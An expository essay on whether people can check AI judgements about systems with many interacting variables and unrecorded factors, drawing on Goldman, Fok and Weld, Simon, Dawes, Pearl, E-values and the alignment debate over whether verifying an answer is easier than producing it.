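# Human checking of judgements from systems with many interacting variables and hidden unknowns

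## What checking a judgement involves

Hospitals, banks, employers and public agencies use AI systems to forecast, diagnose, estimate risks and recommend actions, and often a person must approve the output before anyone acts on it. This assumes that the person can tell a sound output from an unsound one. But people reason poorly about systems with many interacting variables, and any person's or database's picture of such a system may leave out something important. How much these limits matter depends partly on what "checking" means, because the word covers several activities that require quite different things of a person.

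A computer system on a hospital ward might take in forty measurements on a patient recovering from surgery (pulse, temperature, kidney function, white-cell count, drug doses and so on) and advise sending the patient home. A doctor must accept or refuse the advice. The advice is a *judgement*, which here means any forecast, diagnosis, risk estimate or recommendation, whether from a person or a machine. The doctor is the *checker*.

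The forty measurements have to be considered together to judge the patient's risk. A high white-cell count usually suggests infection, but steroids also raise the count, so the same reading is less alarming in a patient who had a steroid the day before. This is an *interaction*, which means that the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

A *hidden factor* is a variable that affects the outcome but is unknown to the checker, missing from the system's data, or both. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard notation for part of this idea: $Y$ for the outcome, $X$ for the features available to the model, and $Z$ for "unobservables", features that influence $Y$ but are not available to the model. The term "unobservables" therefore leaves out factors that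 only the checker lacks.

Hidden factors are possible because a patient is an *open system*, one subject to influences that no model of it includes. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) illustrates the idea with a person who says, "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but she is out because her mother has died. Her statement may look false, but it was incomplete, since it made no allowance for such an event. Oreskes and her co-authors hold that only closed systems can be verified in the strict sense. A mathematical proof is closed because its symbols have fixed meanings. By that standard nobody can verify a discharge recommendation, and the doctor needs only good enough grounds to act on it or to refuse.

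*Ground truth* is the correct answer or actual outcome used to score a judgement. For the discharge, it might be whether the patient returns as an emergency within thirty days. Scoring a judgement this way has two complications. First, a single outcome is a poor test of a judgement about risk. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two imaginary loan applications with identical details and identical advice from the system; one borrower defaults and the other repays. If the outcome decides whether the lender was right to follow the advice, the lender was right in one case and wrong in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the lender had reason to expect the system to do better than a person would. Second, ground truth often exists for only one of the available decisions. Holstein and colleagues give the example of a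 child-abuse hotline, where the result of an investigation exists only if a worker chose to open one. Likewise, if the doctor keeps the patient in, nobody learns how the patient would have fared at home, which is the outcome needed to test the doctor's decision.

### Three ways to check

The doctor could work out the answer again. She puts the advice aside, goes through the measurements and reaches her own view. For this she needs the data, the time, and a skill at the task not far below the system's. She also needs a view that the advice has not already shaped. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical essay on how laypeople can choose between specialists, gives the condition under which a second opinion adds evidence. Let $H$ be the claim that the patient can safely go home, $X(H)$ the system's endorsement of it and $Y(H)$ the doctor's. Her agreement strengthens the case only if

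$$P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \,\&\, H) > P(Y(H) \mid X(H) \,\&\, \neg H),$$

that is, only if she is more likely to agree with the system when it is right than when it is wrong. A doctor who goes along equally often either way adds nothing, even if she withholds her agreement half the time. Goldman had in mind a guru and his followers, but the algebra is the same for a machine and a doctor. And when she disagrees, she has two answers in front of her and still needs some reason to think that hers is the better one.

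The doctor could instead check the reasons given. She then doesn't have to search for an answer herself, provided she can assess both the premises and whether the conclusion follows from them. Fok and Weld use a maze to show how much easier this can be. Finding out whether a maze has a way through may take an exhaustive search, but if the system's answer is yes and includes a route, the checker only has to trace it. This check can confirm the answer but not refute it, since a route that runs through a wall does not prove that no route exists. Its usefulness also depends heavily on the question. If the maze has three exits and the task is to find the nearest, a route to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld conjecture that the checker would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Deciding whether to discharge a patient looks more like this second task, because the doctor is comparing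 home with another night on the ward, and a list of reassuring readings covers only half of that comparison.

Reasons from a risk model are usually a list of the inputs that carried the most weight. Fok and Weld argue that such lists describe how the system reached its answer but don't let anyone establish whether the answer is right. Plausible reasons can accompany a wrong answer, and if a right answer comes with bad reasons, a doctor who spots the flaw either rejects a sound judgement or has to work through the case from scratch. Forty interacting measurements are also more than a person can hold in working memory at once.

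Lawmakers have nonetheless relied on this way of checking. Under the U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360j*, some software that advises clinicians falls outside the rules for medical devices if, among other conditions, its purpose includes enabling professionals to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to a consultancy's transcript of that guidance, Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against, for example, software that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a clinician to revise and finalise, a use similar to the one in the ward example.

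In its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects a reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, to consider the data behind it, and to have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO also acknowledges that profiling, the automated assessment of a person from their data, is often too complex for reviewers to explain or challenge fully.

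A checker who cannot assess an argument may still learn something from how well its defender answers objections. Goldman suggests that if one expert answers every objection and her rival answers none, a listener may infer that she knows more, though he warns that a practised speaker can give the same impression. The debate method, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, relies on a similar idea.

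The remaining way to check a judgement is to ignore the reasoning and compare past judgements with results. Goldman gives the example of an eclipse. People living in 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who repeatedly sees a forecaster proved right on claims like this can conclude, without being an expert, that the forecaster is one. The same goes for a mechanic who repeatedly names the repair that gets a broken air conditioner running, because there are so many possible wrong repairs that luck is an unlikely explanation. A yes-or-no judgement, such as whether to discharge a patient, is much easier to get right by luck, so the doctor would want a longer record.

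A doctor can make this kind of check without understanding the system, but she needs judgements logged before their outcomes were known, the outcomes themselves, and reason to think that today's patient resembles the earlier ones. Oreskes and colleagues give reasons for caution about the last of these. Two errors in a model can cancel out, so that a faulty model matches the data unnoticed, and conditions can change after the period the data cover. A record also shows only how well the system performs overall. Fok and Weld point out that if the doctor always follows either her own judgement or the system's, depending on which has the better record, the two together can do no better than the better one alone. To do better, she needs a way to identify the patients about whom the system is wrong.

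### Who knows about the hidden factor

Suppose that a patient lives alone, but the system's data doesn't record this. Suppose also that 4 in 100 patients with readings like these come back as emergencies. The rate is 12 in 100 among the fifth of them who live alone and 2 in 100 among the rest. The system's estimate of 4 per cent is correct for the data it has, but the right figure for this patient is 12 per cent. Human review can help here because the doctor has *private information*, which is relevant information that she knows and the system's data lacks. She can improve the estimate by taking into account that the patient lives alone, even if she is no better than the system at weighing forty measurements.

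But if the data already include the patient's household, she will count the same fact twice, so she has to know what information the system has used. She also needs some idea of how much the fact matters. Private information is often less clear-cut than a living arrangement. Holstein and colleagues mention a physician who notices a change in a patient's emotional state while the system handles the stream of data from the bedside monitors. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter weighs a tool's ranking of interview answers alongside CVs, which provide further information.

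A hospital could test whether its doctors have private information when they check a system's judgements, even if they cannot put what they see into words. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) describes such a test. Let $R_X$ be the best expected score that a perfectly rational decision-maker could reach using the system's data $X$, and let $R_{X \cup A}$ be the best expected score using the same data plus the humans' own decisions $A$. If $R_{X \cup A}$ is higher, the decisions carry information that the data lack. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when a system errs in the opposite direction to a human, estimating too high where she estimates too low, she can adopt strategies that guarantee an improvement in expected utility.

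The system may also be better informed than the doctor. It advises discharging the patient, but the doctor suspects an infection because the white-cell count is high. Another hospital gave the patient a steroid two days ago, and the dose is in the system's data, on a page of the record that she has not opened. The advice looks like a blunder to her, and she may refuse a sound judgement for what are, on her information, good medical reasons. She could not distinguish it from the advice of a system that had simply given the count too little weight. Pointing out the steroid would resolve the matter, because it is a single fact whose meaning any doctor recognises. It would be harder to point out a faint pattern across fifteen readings that medicine has no name for.

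Some factors are also unknown to both the doctor and the system. Suppose the patient's pharmacy is about to dispense the wrong strength of a blood thinner, while a second patient, identical in everything the doctor and the system can observe, will get the right tablets. Any rule the doctor reaches by thinking harder will give the same answer for both, so if one should stay in hospital and the other should go home, she will be wrong about one of them. She can still change her general policy by reflecting that things go wrong after discharge. She might ask for a wider margin of safety for everybody, which would be sensible if a death at home is far worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.

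To know that, somebody has to get new information, by ringing the pharmacy or ordering another test. Patient outcomes are a cruder check. If more patients come back than the system forecast, something is probably missing or wrong, but the count does not identify it. According to a summary in the National Law Review, under the FDA's guidance software should also present the clinician with relevant "unknowns". This should help when a test has not been run, though it cannot help with a possibility that nobody has thought of.

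The doctor will often not know which of these situations she is in. Her unease about a discharge may come from something only she has noticed, or from not knowing something that is in the data.

### Predicting and checking are different abilities

People who are bad at predicting complex systems may still be good at checking predictions about them. Someone who could never have forecast an eclipse, for example, can confirm the forecast on the day. Goldman traces the problem of checking judgements one could not make oneself to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system faces much the same question, and a good record may answer it. The doctor on the ward has the narrower problem of telling whether a particular recommendation is one of the bad ones.

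Fok and Weld use an example to separate the ability to check an answer from the ability to predict it. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories with help from a system that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Both can tell perfectly when the system is correct, and they do the work themselves when it is not. Avery's accuracy is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 82$ per cent and Blake's is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 55$ per cent. Since they check equally well, the whole gap comes from how well they predict.

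Checking can also change the results while skill at prediction stays the same. Suppose a system picks the right disease, out of many candidates, for 90 patients in 100. A doctor working alone is right for 80, including 8 of the 10 that the system gets wrong. If she always accepts the system's answer, the pair gets 90 right. If she always substitutes her own, they get 80. If she could tell exactly which ten answers were wrong and replaced only those, they would get 98.

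Checking a judgement and predicting the answer are the same ability in some conditions. If the judgement is yes-or-no, knowing that it is wrong is the same as knowing the right answer. If the system gives no reasons that a person can trace, the record is too sparse to use, and the checker has no private information, she can only work out the answer again. She then checks only as well as she predicts, so evidence that people predict complex systems badly is direct evidence that people check badly in this situation too. If she has any of traceable reasons, a usable record or private information, that evidence is a much weaker guide to how well she can check.

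## Why judgements that rest on many interacting variables are hard to check in parts

A doctor with forty measurements of a patient will probably check a discharge recommendation piece by piece. She sees that the kidneys look fine, the temperature is down, and the drug doses are normal. This works if the patient's risk is roughly the sum of the risks from each piece. It can fail if the measurements interact, and forty measurements can interact in a great many ways.

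Take ten variables, each of which is either on or off. They have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. *A lasso for hierarchical interactions* (2012), a paper on statistical methods for finding interactions, gives the number of interactions among $k$ out of $p$ variables as $\binom{p}{k}$, so ten variables have 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on. The total over all sizes is

$$\sum_{k=2}^{10} \binom{10}{k} = 2^{10} - 10 - 1 = 1{,}013.$$

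Any rule that links the ten variables to an outcome amounts to a constant, ten separate effects and up to 1,013 interactions. If the doctor starts from a typical patient and works out what happens when any one variable changes, and then when any two change together, she has covered $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$ of the 1,024 combinations, which leaves 968. Forty measurements have 780 pairs and about a trillion combinations, even if each measurement is only "high" or "low".

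This counts possible interactions, most of which may be zero or close to it in a real system. In the worst case, though, a partial check gives no information about the danger. Suppose a patient is in danger if an odd number of the ten variables are on, and safe otherwise. Each variable is on for half of all patients, independently of the rest. The doctor checks nine of them and finds seven on. If the tenth is off, seven are on and the patient is in danger. If it is on, eight are on and the patient is safe. The chance of danger is still one half, as it was before she checked any of the variables.

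If the rule is instead that a patient is in danger when six or more of the ten variables are on, a checker who knows nine of the values can tell whether the patient is in danger unless exactly five of the nine are on. That happens for $126/512$, or about 25 per cent, of patients. If she guesses for those patients, she is right about 88 per cent of the time overall. Under the odd-number rule, which mathematicians call *parity*, she is right half the time.

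Parity is a simple rule, and a doctor who knew it and all ten values would only have to count. If even one value is hidden, she can do no better than chance, just as if nine were hidden. This result depends on each variable being on for half of patients. If the tenth variable is on for nine patients in ten, she can assume that it is on and be right 90 per cent of the time.

### Why real systems are often easier

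In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a general reason to expect systems such as bodies and economies to be more manageable than parity functions. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if its parts interact strongly within themselves and weakly with each other. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be nearly the same temperature, but the rooms will still differ. After a few days, the whole building will be at almost the same temperature.

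In any such system, each part behaves almost independently of the others over a short period. Over a long period it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough. If forty measurements fall into eight groups of five, a checker has to consider 80 pairs within the groups and 28 between the groups' overall states, a total of 108 instead of 780.

Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he argued that such systems are common in nature because complex things have time to form when they are built from stable sub-assemblies. He imagined two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts and often stop to answer the telephone. One works in stable units of ten, while the other's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. With a 1 per cent chance of interruption at each part, the second watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long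 per watch.

Checking a judgement in parts requires the links between the parts to be weak. Simon noted an exception in economics, where consumption has strong links to most other parts of the economy. Sepsis, an infection that sets off failures in several organs, creates similarly strong links in a patient. The parts are also independent only over the short run, and the thirty days covered by a risk estimate may not be short for a body. People may also overestimate how common systems with weakly linked parts are, because the examples that come to mind are the ones people have managed to understand. Simon conceded that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a commentary on his view of society, calls that view "significantly incomplete" beside later work on complex adaptive systems. That seems fair as a warning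 about social forecasts, but it doesn't show that a hospital or a firm lacks distinct parts, such as departments.

In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) measured how large interactions tend to be, using 113 data sets from published engineering experiments in which several factors varied together. Designers of such experiments had long observed that few effects matter much, that separate effects tend to be larger than interactions, and that interactions tend to involve factors which matter on their own. Li measured these regularities and also found that most active two-factor interactions reinforced the separate effects when engineers used those effects to raise the response, but counteracted them when engineers used them to lower it. So someone who adds up the separate benefits of several measures to reduce a failure rate, for example, will tend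 to overestimate the total reduction.

Statisticians often build such regularities into their models. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (2025) describes two versions of this practice. "Strong hierarchy" allows an interaction only if both variables also have effects of their own, while "weak hierarchy" requires this of only one. One justification is that variables with large separate effects are more likely to interact. But the restriction is also a way to cope with limited data, and it would exclude parity from the start, because under parity no variable has any effect on average. A model may therefore lack surprising interactions only because its builder did not allow them.

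Proteins provide a stricter test, because biologists can make and measure tens of thousands or more variants of one protein. *Minimum epistasis interpolation for sequence-function relationships* cites abundant evidence that the effects of single mutations and pairs of mutations are not enough to describe the results. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, attribute much of this apparent complexity to the methods used. Most studies measured each variant against one reference protein, so noise and local quirks spread through the calculation and appeared as interactions among many mutations. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, a study of a protein that controls genes, likewise found that interactions among three mutations explained very little.

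*Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, a reply to Park and colleagues, accepts that the separate effects of mutations and their pairwise interactions account for almost all the variation in some proteins, but argues that interactions among three or more mutations can still be decisive. Several mutations may do nothing individually and yet, together, allow a protein to bind to a target. A model can therefore fit very well on average and still fail on the combinations that matter most. Similarly, a doctor who checks four findings one at a time could correctly judge each harmless by itself and still send home a patient for whom the combination is dangerous.

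A system without higher interactions can still be hard for an unaided person to check. The transcription-factor study found that separate and pairwise effects were dense, with virtually every possible mutation contributing. If the same were true of the forty measurements, the doctor would have to weigh 40 separate effects and 780 pairs.

### How far simple addition goes

She may not need to weigh them precisely. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined what happens if one puts each variable on a common scale, points it in the right direction and adds everything up with equal weights. For graduate students at the University of Illinois, an equal-weight sum of ten measures correlated .60 with first-year grades. Weights fitted to the data by regression managed .57 on new cases. For later faculty ratings of students at Oregon the figures were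 .48 and .38, while the admissions committee's own ratings correlated only .19 with the faculty's. (The wider contest between experts and formulas has a literature of its own.)

One reason is that the exact weights matter little. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ still correlate .80. Another reason is that estimating good weights takes a lot of data. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before its weights beat equal ones. Ten variables would therefore require 150 to 200 patients. Adding their 45 pairs raises this to 825 to 1,100, and including all 1,023 terms raises it to more than 15,000.

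The method requires that a higher value of each variable point to a higher outcome whatever the values of the others, a condition Dawes calls *conditional monotonicity*. Interactions may change the size of an effect but not its direction. The white-cell count from the discharge example probably meets this condition, since a high count is less alarming after a steroid but hardly reassuring. Intravenous fluids do not, because they help a dehydrated patient and can harm one with heart failure.

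An experiment that Dawes reports shows how large the effect of this condition can be. Participants estimated the values of ellipses that differed in size, eccentricity and greyness. The true value was $ij + jk + ik$, where $i$, $j$ and $k$ stand for the three features, so every term was an interaction. Even so, an equal-weight sum of the three features correlated .97 with the true values, while the participants' estimates correlated .84 on average.

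It is easy to see why. Suppose each feature takes the values 1 to 7 equally often and independently, and write $i = 4 + a$, $j = 4 + b$ and $k = 4 + c$. Then

$$ij + jk + ik = 48 + 8(a + b + c) + (ab + bc + ac).$$

The middle term is simple addition, and it accounts for 768 of the 816 units of variance, so the outcome's correlation with a simple sum is $\sqrt{768/816} \approx .97$. If the scale is shifted so that each feature runs from −3 to 3, the constant and the middle term vanish, only $ab + bc + ac$ is left, and the correlation with a simple sum is zero. The interactions in the formula are the same in both cases, but raising one feature now lowers the outcome whenever the sum of the other two is negative.

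Dawes summarizes the evidence as showing that experts are good at choosing the right variables and knowing whether each one predicts a higher or lower outcome, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did.

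Some judgements can be checked in parts. In 1974 Denver's police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which opponents called needlessly cruel. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, then asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on each of those aims (stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury, sparing bystanders), so nobody had to judge a bullet as a whole. Since the policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the aims, the researchers weighted them equally. The top-scoring bullet was more effective at stopping an attacker than the one then in use and less likely to injure than the chief's choice, and the city council accepted it.

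The doctor could keep a similar tally of warning signs. It would help her rank patients, but not confirm that a particular patient's risk is 4 per cent. If the system's estimate is far from her tally, the system may have picked up an interaction she missed or made a mistake, and she can't tell which from the tally. Yet the system would hardly be worth buying if it always agreed with the tally, so the tally helps her least in the cases where the system has most to add.

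### Whether checking is easier than producing

All this concerns a checker who has to combine the parts herself. Some AI researchers think the problem is less serious than it looks, because checking an answer is generally easier than producing one. Leike (2023) argues this in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* with everyday examples: it is easier to see who is winning a match than to play well, easier to choose a smartphone than to build one, and easier to confirm a bug in a program than to find it. He also cites the computer science class *NP*, whose problems have solutions that are quick to check, such as a route through a maze. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly.

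In all these examples, the checker relies mostly on something outside their own head. The match has a score, the buyer can try the phone, and the programmer can run the code on the input that is supposed to break it. A discharge recommendation can't be checked this way on the day it is made. Leike allows for exceptions, mostly from cryptography. He also said he did not know whether we have a good system for telling what good economic policy is, and an economy is much closer to the subject here than a football match is.

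AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objects in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the appeal to NP is nearly circular, because NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general method can check, for every program, whether it will stop.

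Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who also works on alignment, replied that this misreads the theory, which classifies questions and leaves the method of proof open. If the question is fixed and any valid method of proof is allowed, checking is never harder than producing, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the producer's own procedure. This is correct but doesn't help the doctor much, because running that procedure means working out the answer again, and she is checking the system because it can do something she can't. The theorem compares two tasks for the same computer, but the practical dispute is about a producer and a checker with different abilities.

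I think the halting example is also a poor model of a diagnosis because the producer gets to choose the program. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that if he asks for a program that halts and gets one he can't assess, he can send it back and ask for one that obviously halts. This is good advice for recommendations. A hospital could refuse an intricate argument that a patient needs no follow-up and ask for a plan with a nurse's visit on the second day, which is easier to approve. But a doctor has to diagnose the patient who comes in, even if another patient would be easier to diagnose. Forecasts have the same problem, since the easiest forecast to check may not be the true one.

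Christiano's stronger point is that although it is extremely hard to tell whether software is secure, it is usually quite easy to confirm a correct claim that it has a particular hole. He had looked at entries to a contest for programs with deliberately hidden flaws, and found that laypeople could recognise the flaws fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice the flaws that are hard to recognise, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano responded by looking at cases where the truth can come out even if people don't recognise the flaw. For example, someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

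Another participant in the exchange pointed out that confirming flaws one at a time never establishes that none is left, which matters a great deal for complex systems. A doctor can look into "Keep him in, because the steroid is hiding an infection" because it is a claim about one interaction, whereas "He is safe to go home" is a claim that no combination of the forty measurements, and nothing outside them, is dangerous. An assistant that points out problems therefore helps far more with catching wrong approvals than with establishing that an approval is right. Even a specific warning is harder to settle than a reported software hole, which someone can prove is real by breaking in. The doctor has no equivalent test, because she can't undo the result if she sends the patient home to find out.

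How much this matters depends on how many errors the checker has to catch. Wentworth argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. Christiano thinks that a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work. Both seem right about different situations. A hospital with thousands of discharges a year can learn a lot from a reviewer who catches a third of the bad discharges, if it knows roughly what share she catches. But if the same reviewer checked a single irreversible decision that was wrong, she would miss the error two times in three.

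In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith sorts research by AI systems according to how people can evaluate it, which explains some of this disagreement. In some fields, good work raises a clear number. In what he calls normal science, there is no single number, but experiments and formal methods such as mathematical proof keep correcting people's opinions, and the human record of evaluation is fairly good. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, people can only think and argue, and they never get to see the answer. He considers the human record there pretty weak, and points to how long the disagreements last. Leike claims that research into AI alignment is easier to evaluate than to produce. Carlsmith considers this a reasonable hope for the experimental part of that research and a much shakier one for the rest.

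Judgements about complex systems don't fall neatly into one of these groups. Carlsmith notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to whatever data exist. He counts work as conceptual if no test is available *before* people need to evaluate it. By that standard, the same system can make judgements of both kinds. Its discharge recommendations as a whole can be tested, because thousands of earlier patients have gone home and either come back or not. Its advice about one unusual patient this afternoon may not be testable if few earlier patients resemble him. A forecast of how a new tax will change a country over twenty years is even harder to test, because there is only one country and the decision can't wait for the result.

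Splitting such a judgement into smaller tasks may not make it easier to check. Carlsmith imagines a giant team of ordinary online workers evaluating new research in string theory. The work is split into many pieces, and AI systems debate the relevant points for the workers. He doubts that they would get far. Even if each worker handled a piece competently, there might be no one who could tell whether the pieces support the conclusion. He raises a similar difficulty about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. Experiments can test much of the evidence, but someone still has to combine the results into one estimate of the risk, and that step is partly conceptual.

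Carlsmith suggests that when people can't evaluate an output directly, they also examine the process that produced it and ask whether an AI system that does well where they can check it will do as well where they can't. The doctor would then be relying on the system's record again, which is a good guide only if no new interaction between variables makes this patient different from the earlier ones.

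## What the data cannot show when a factor is missing

Cleverer analysis of the same records will not always make up for a variable that nobody recorded, whereas an interaction among forty recorded measurements is present in the data, though it may be hard to find. The harm is greatest when the missing variable is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect and so distorts the link between them.

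Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same infection, half of whom took a new drug.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 40 of 80 recover (50%) | 8 of 20 recover (40%) |
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 recover (90%) | 64 of 80 recover (80%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 recover (58%) | 72 of 100 recover (72%) |

Treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both the severe and the mild cases, but less often overall. Statisticians call this reversal *Simpson's paradox*. It happens here because the doctors gave the drug mostly to severe cases, who were less likely to recover whether or not they took it. Half the patients are severe cases, so a fair comparison gives severe and mild cases equal weight. By that comparison, 70 per cent would recover if everyone took the drug and 60 per cent if nobody did.

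Suppose the hospital never recorded severity, so only the bottom row is left. A second hospital has the same bottom row, but its doctors prescribe at the toss of a coin, so the fall in recoveries from 72 to 58 per cent there is caused by the drug. The first hospital should give its drug to everyone and the second to nobody, but because their records are identical, any analyst who works from the records alone, human or machine, will give both the same advice and be wrong about one of them. Data on two million patients would not help, because they would only estimate the same two percentages more precisely. According to Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, the way to prove that data cannot settle an effect is to find two causal models that agree on everything observed but disagree about the effect.

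The missing variable does less harm to a forecast than to a recommendation. "Of patients on this drug, 58 per cent recover" is true in both hospitals as long as doctors keep prescribing as they do now. A checker could compare such forecasts with results for years, find them accurate, and learn nothing about whether to prescribe the drug. The mistake would become apparent only if the first hospital stopped using the drug in the hope of a 72 per cent recovery rate. Its recovery rate would instead fall from 65 per cent to 60.

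A doctor at the bedside can see who is severely ill and knows that her colleagues save the drug for those patients, even if the database includes neither fact.

### Which variables to adjust for

Recording severity is not enough, because somebody also has to know how to use it. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) explains how the same table can call for opposite decisions. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but a coin toss decided who got the drug, and the rows now separate patients with high and normal blood pressure a week later instead of severe and mild cases. Of the treated patients, 80 in 100 now have high blood pressure, against 20 in 100 of the untreated. The drug apparently raises blood pressure, and patients with high blood pressure recover less often. Comparing patients within each row would hide the harm the drug does by raising blood pressure, so the hospital should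 trust the bottom row and drop the drug.

Pearl's rule for choosing which variables to adjust for is the *back-door criterion*. It uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Adjusting for a set of measured variables is enough if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Severity creates such a path because it influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, and comparing patients of equal severity blocks it. Blood pressure a week after treatment fails the first condition because the drug affects it.

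Adjusting for every available variable that came before the treatment can also give a wrong answer. Holding a common cause of two variables fixed removes the association it produces between them, but holding a common *effect* fixed can create an association. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. If someone reports that at least one coin landed tails, the tosses are no longer independent, because heads on the first now guarantees tails on the second. He also draws a diagram in which adjusting for five variables, added one at a time, can reverse the result at each step. For example, students who smoke might get higher grades overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every group of the same age and parental income.

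So "Is the diagram right?" is a better question for a checker than "Did they control for enough?", but the data alone cannot answer it. Pearl says in the 1995 paper that his method tests only whether a diagram's assumptions would be sufficient if true, not whether they are true. The strongest assumptions are the missing arrows, each of which is a claim that one thing does not directly affect another. A diagram of forty measurements has 780 pairs where an arrow could be missing. Still, a doctor who could never weigh forty measurements at once may know that last week's drug can affect today's blood pressure, and this check requires that kind of knowledge.

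Analysts can sometimes estimate an effect even when a confounder is unrecorded. Pearl considers the possibility that an unobserved gene causes both a craving for nicotine and lung cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene affects tar only through smoking, an analyst can estimate how much smoking raises tar, then how much tar raises the risk of cancer among people with the same smoking habits, and combine the two. The analyst does not need to measure the gene, but both assumptions about tar must be correct.

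### What an experiment can settle

A randomised experiment removes the need for most of this knowledge. If treatment is decided by coin toss, the choice can't be influenced by severity, the patient's genes or anything nobody has thought of. Of the 200 patients, about 50 severe and 50 mild cases would end up in each group, and on average 70 treated and 60 untreated patients would recover. In a trial this small, chance could easily hide a difference of that size. By the usual formula, the hospital would need about 350 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

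The result is an average over the patients in the trial, so it can hide interactions. Suppose the drug raises the chance of recovery by 40 points in the third of patients who carry a certain gene and lowers it by 5 points in everyone else. The trial correctly finds an average gain of 10 points. In a town where nobody carries the gene, a doctor who follows the trial will lower her patients' chance of recovery by 5 points, and the trial report will contain no sign of this problem if nobody tested for the gene.

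Trials also often cannot be run, as in the example that opens Pearl's 1995 paper, where farmers insist on deciding for themselves which plots to fumigate.

### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Where there is no trial, an analyst can at least work out how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Write $RR$ for the observed *risk ratio*, which is how many times as likely an outcome is in one group as in another. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by at most $a$ and is at most $b$ times as common in the first group. Then it can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most

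$$B = \frac{ab}{a+b-1}.$$

The bound comes from Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*. A year later, VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduced it to a single number, the *E-value*, by asking how large $a$ and $b$ must be if they are equal. Setting $a = b = E$ and $B = RR$ gives $E^2 = RR(2E - 1)$, and so

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR-1)}.$$

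If the risk ratio between an exposure and an outcome is 2, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least $2 + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.41$ with both to account for the whole association. If its link with one were weaker, its link with the other would have to be stronger.

VanderWeele and Ding apply this to a study in which babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. The study adjusted for income and education but not for smoking. If smoking multiplied the risk of death by four and were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, $B$ would be 1.6, and a risk ratio of at least 2.4 would remain. The E-value is 7.2, or 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval, so smoking would need much stronger associations than these to explain away the result. Another study found 20 per cent less childhood leukaemia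 among breastfed children. That association was statistically highly significant, but its E-value is only 1.8, or 1.4 for the end of the interval nearest to no effect, so a confounder strong enough to explain it is plausible.

The hospital's records provide a test of the method because the hidden factor, severity, is known. Overall, 42 per cent of treated and 28 per cent of untreated patients fail to recover, which gives a risk ratio of 1.5 and an E-value of 2.37. Severe cases are four times as common among the treated, and severity multiplies the risk of not recovering by up to five, so $B$ is 2.5. Confounding this strong could lower the ratio to as little as 0.6. The true ratio is 0.75, which means the drug is beneficial. A checker who had the E-value and thought of severity would have had good reason to distrust the advice against the drug.

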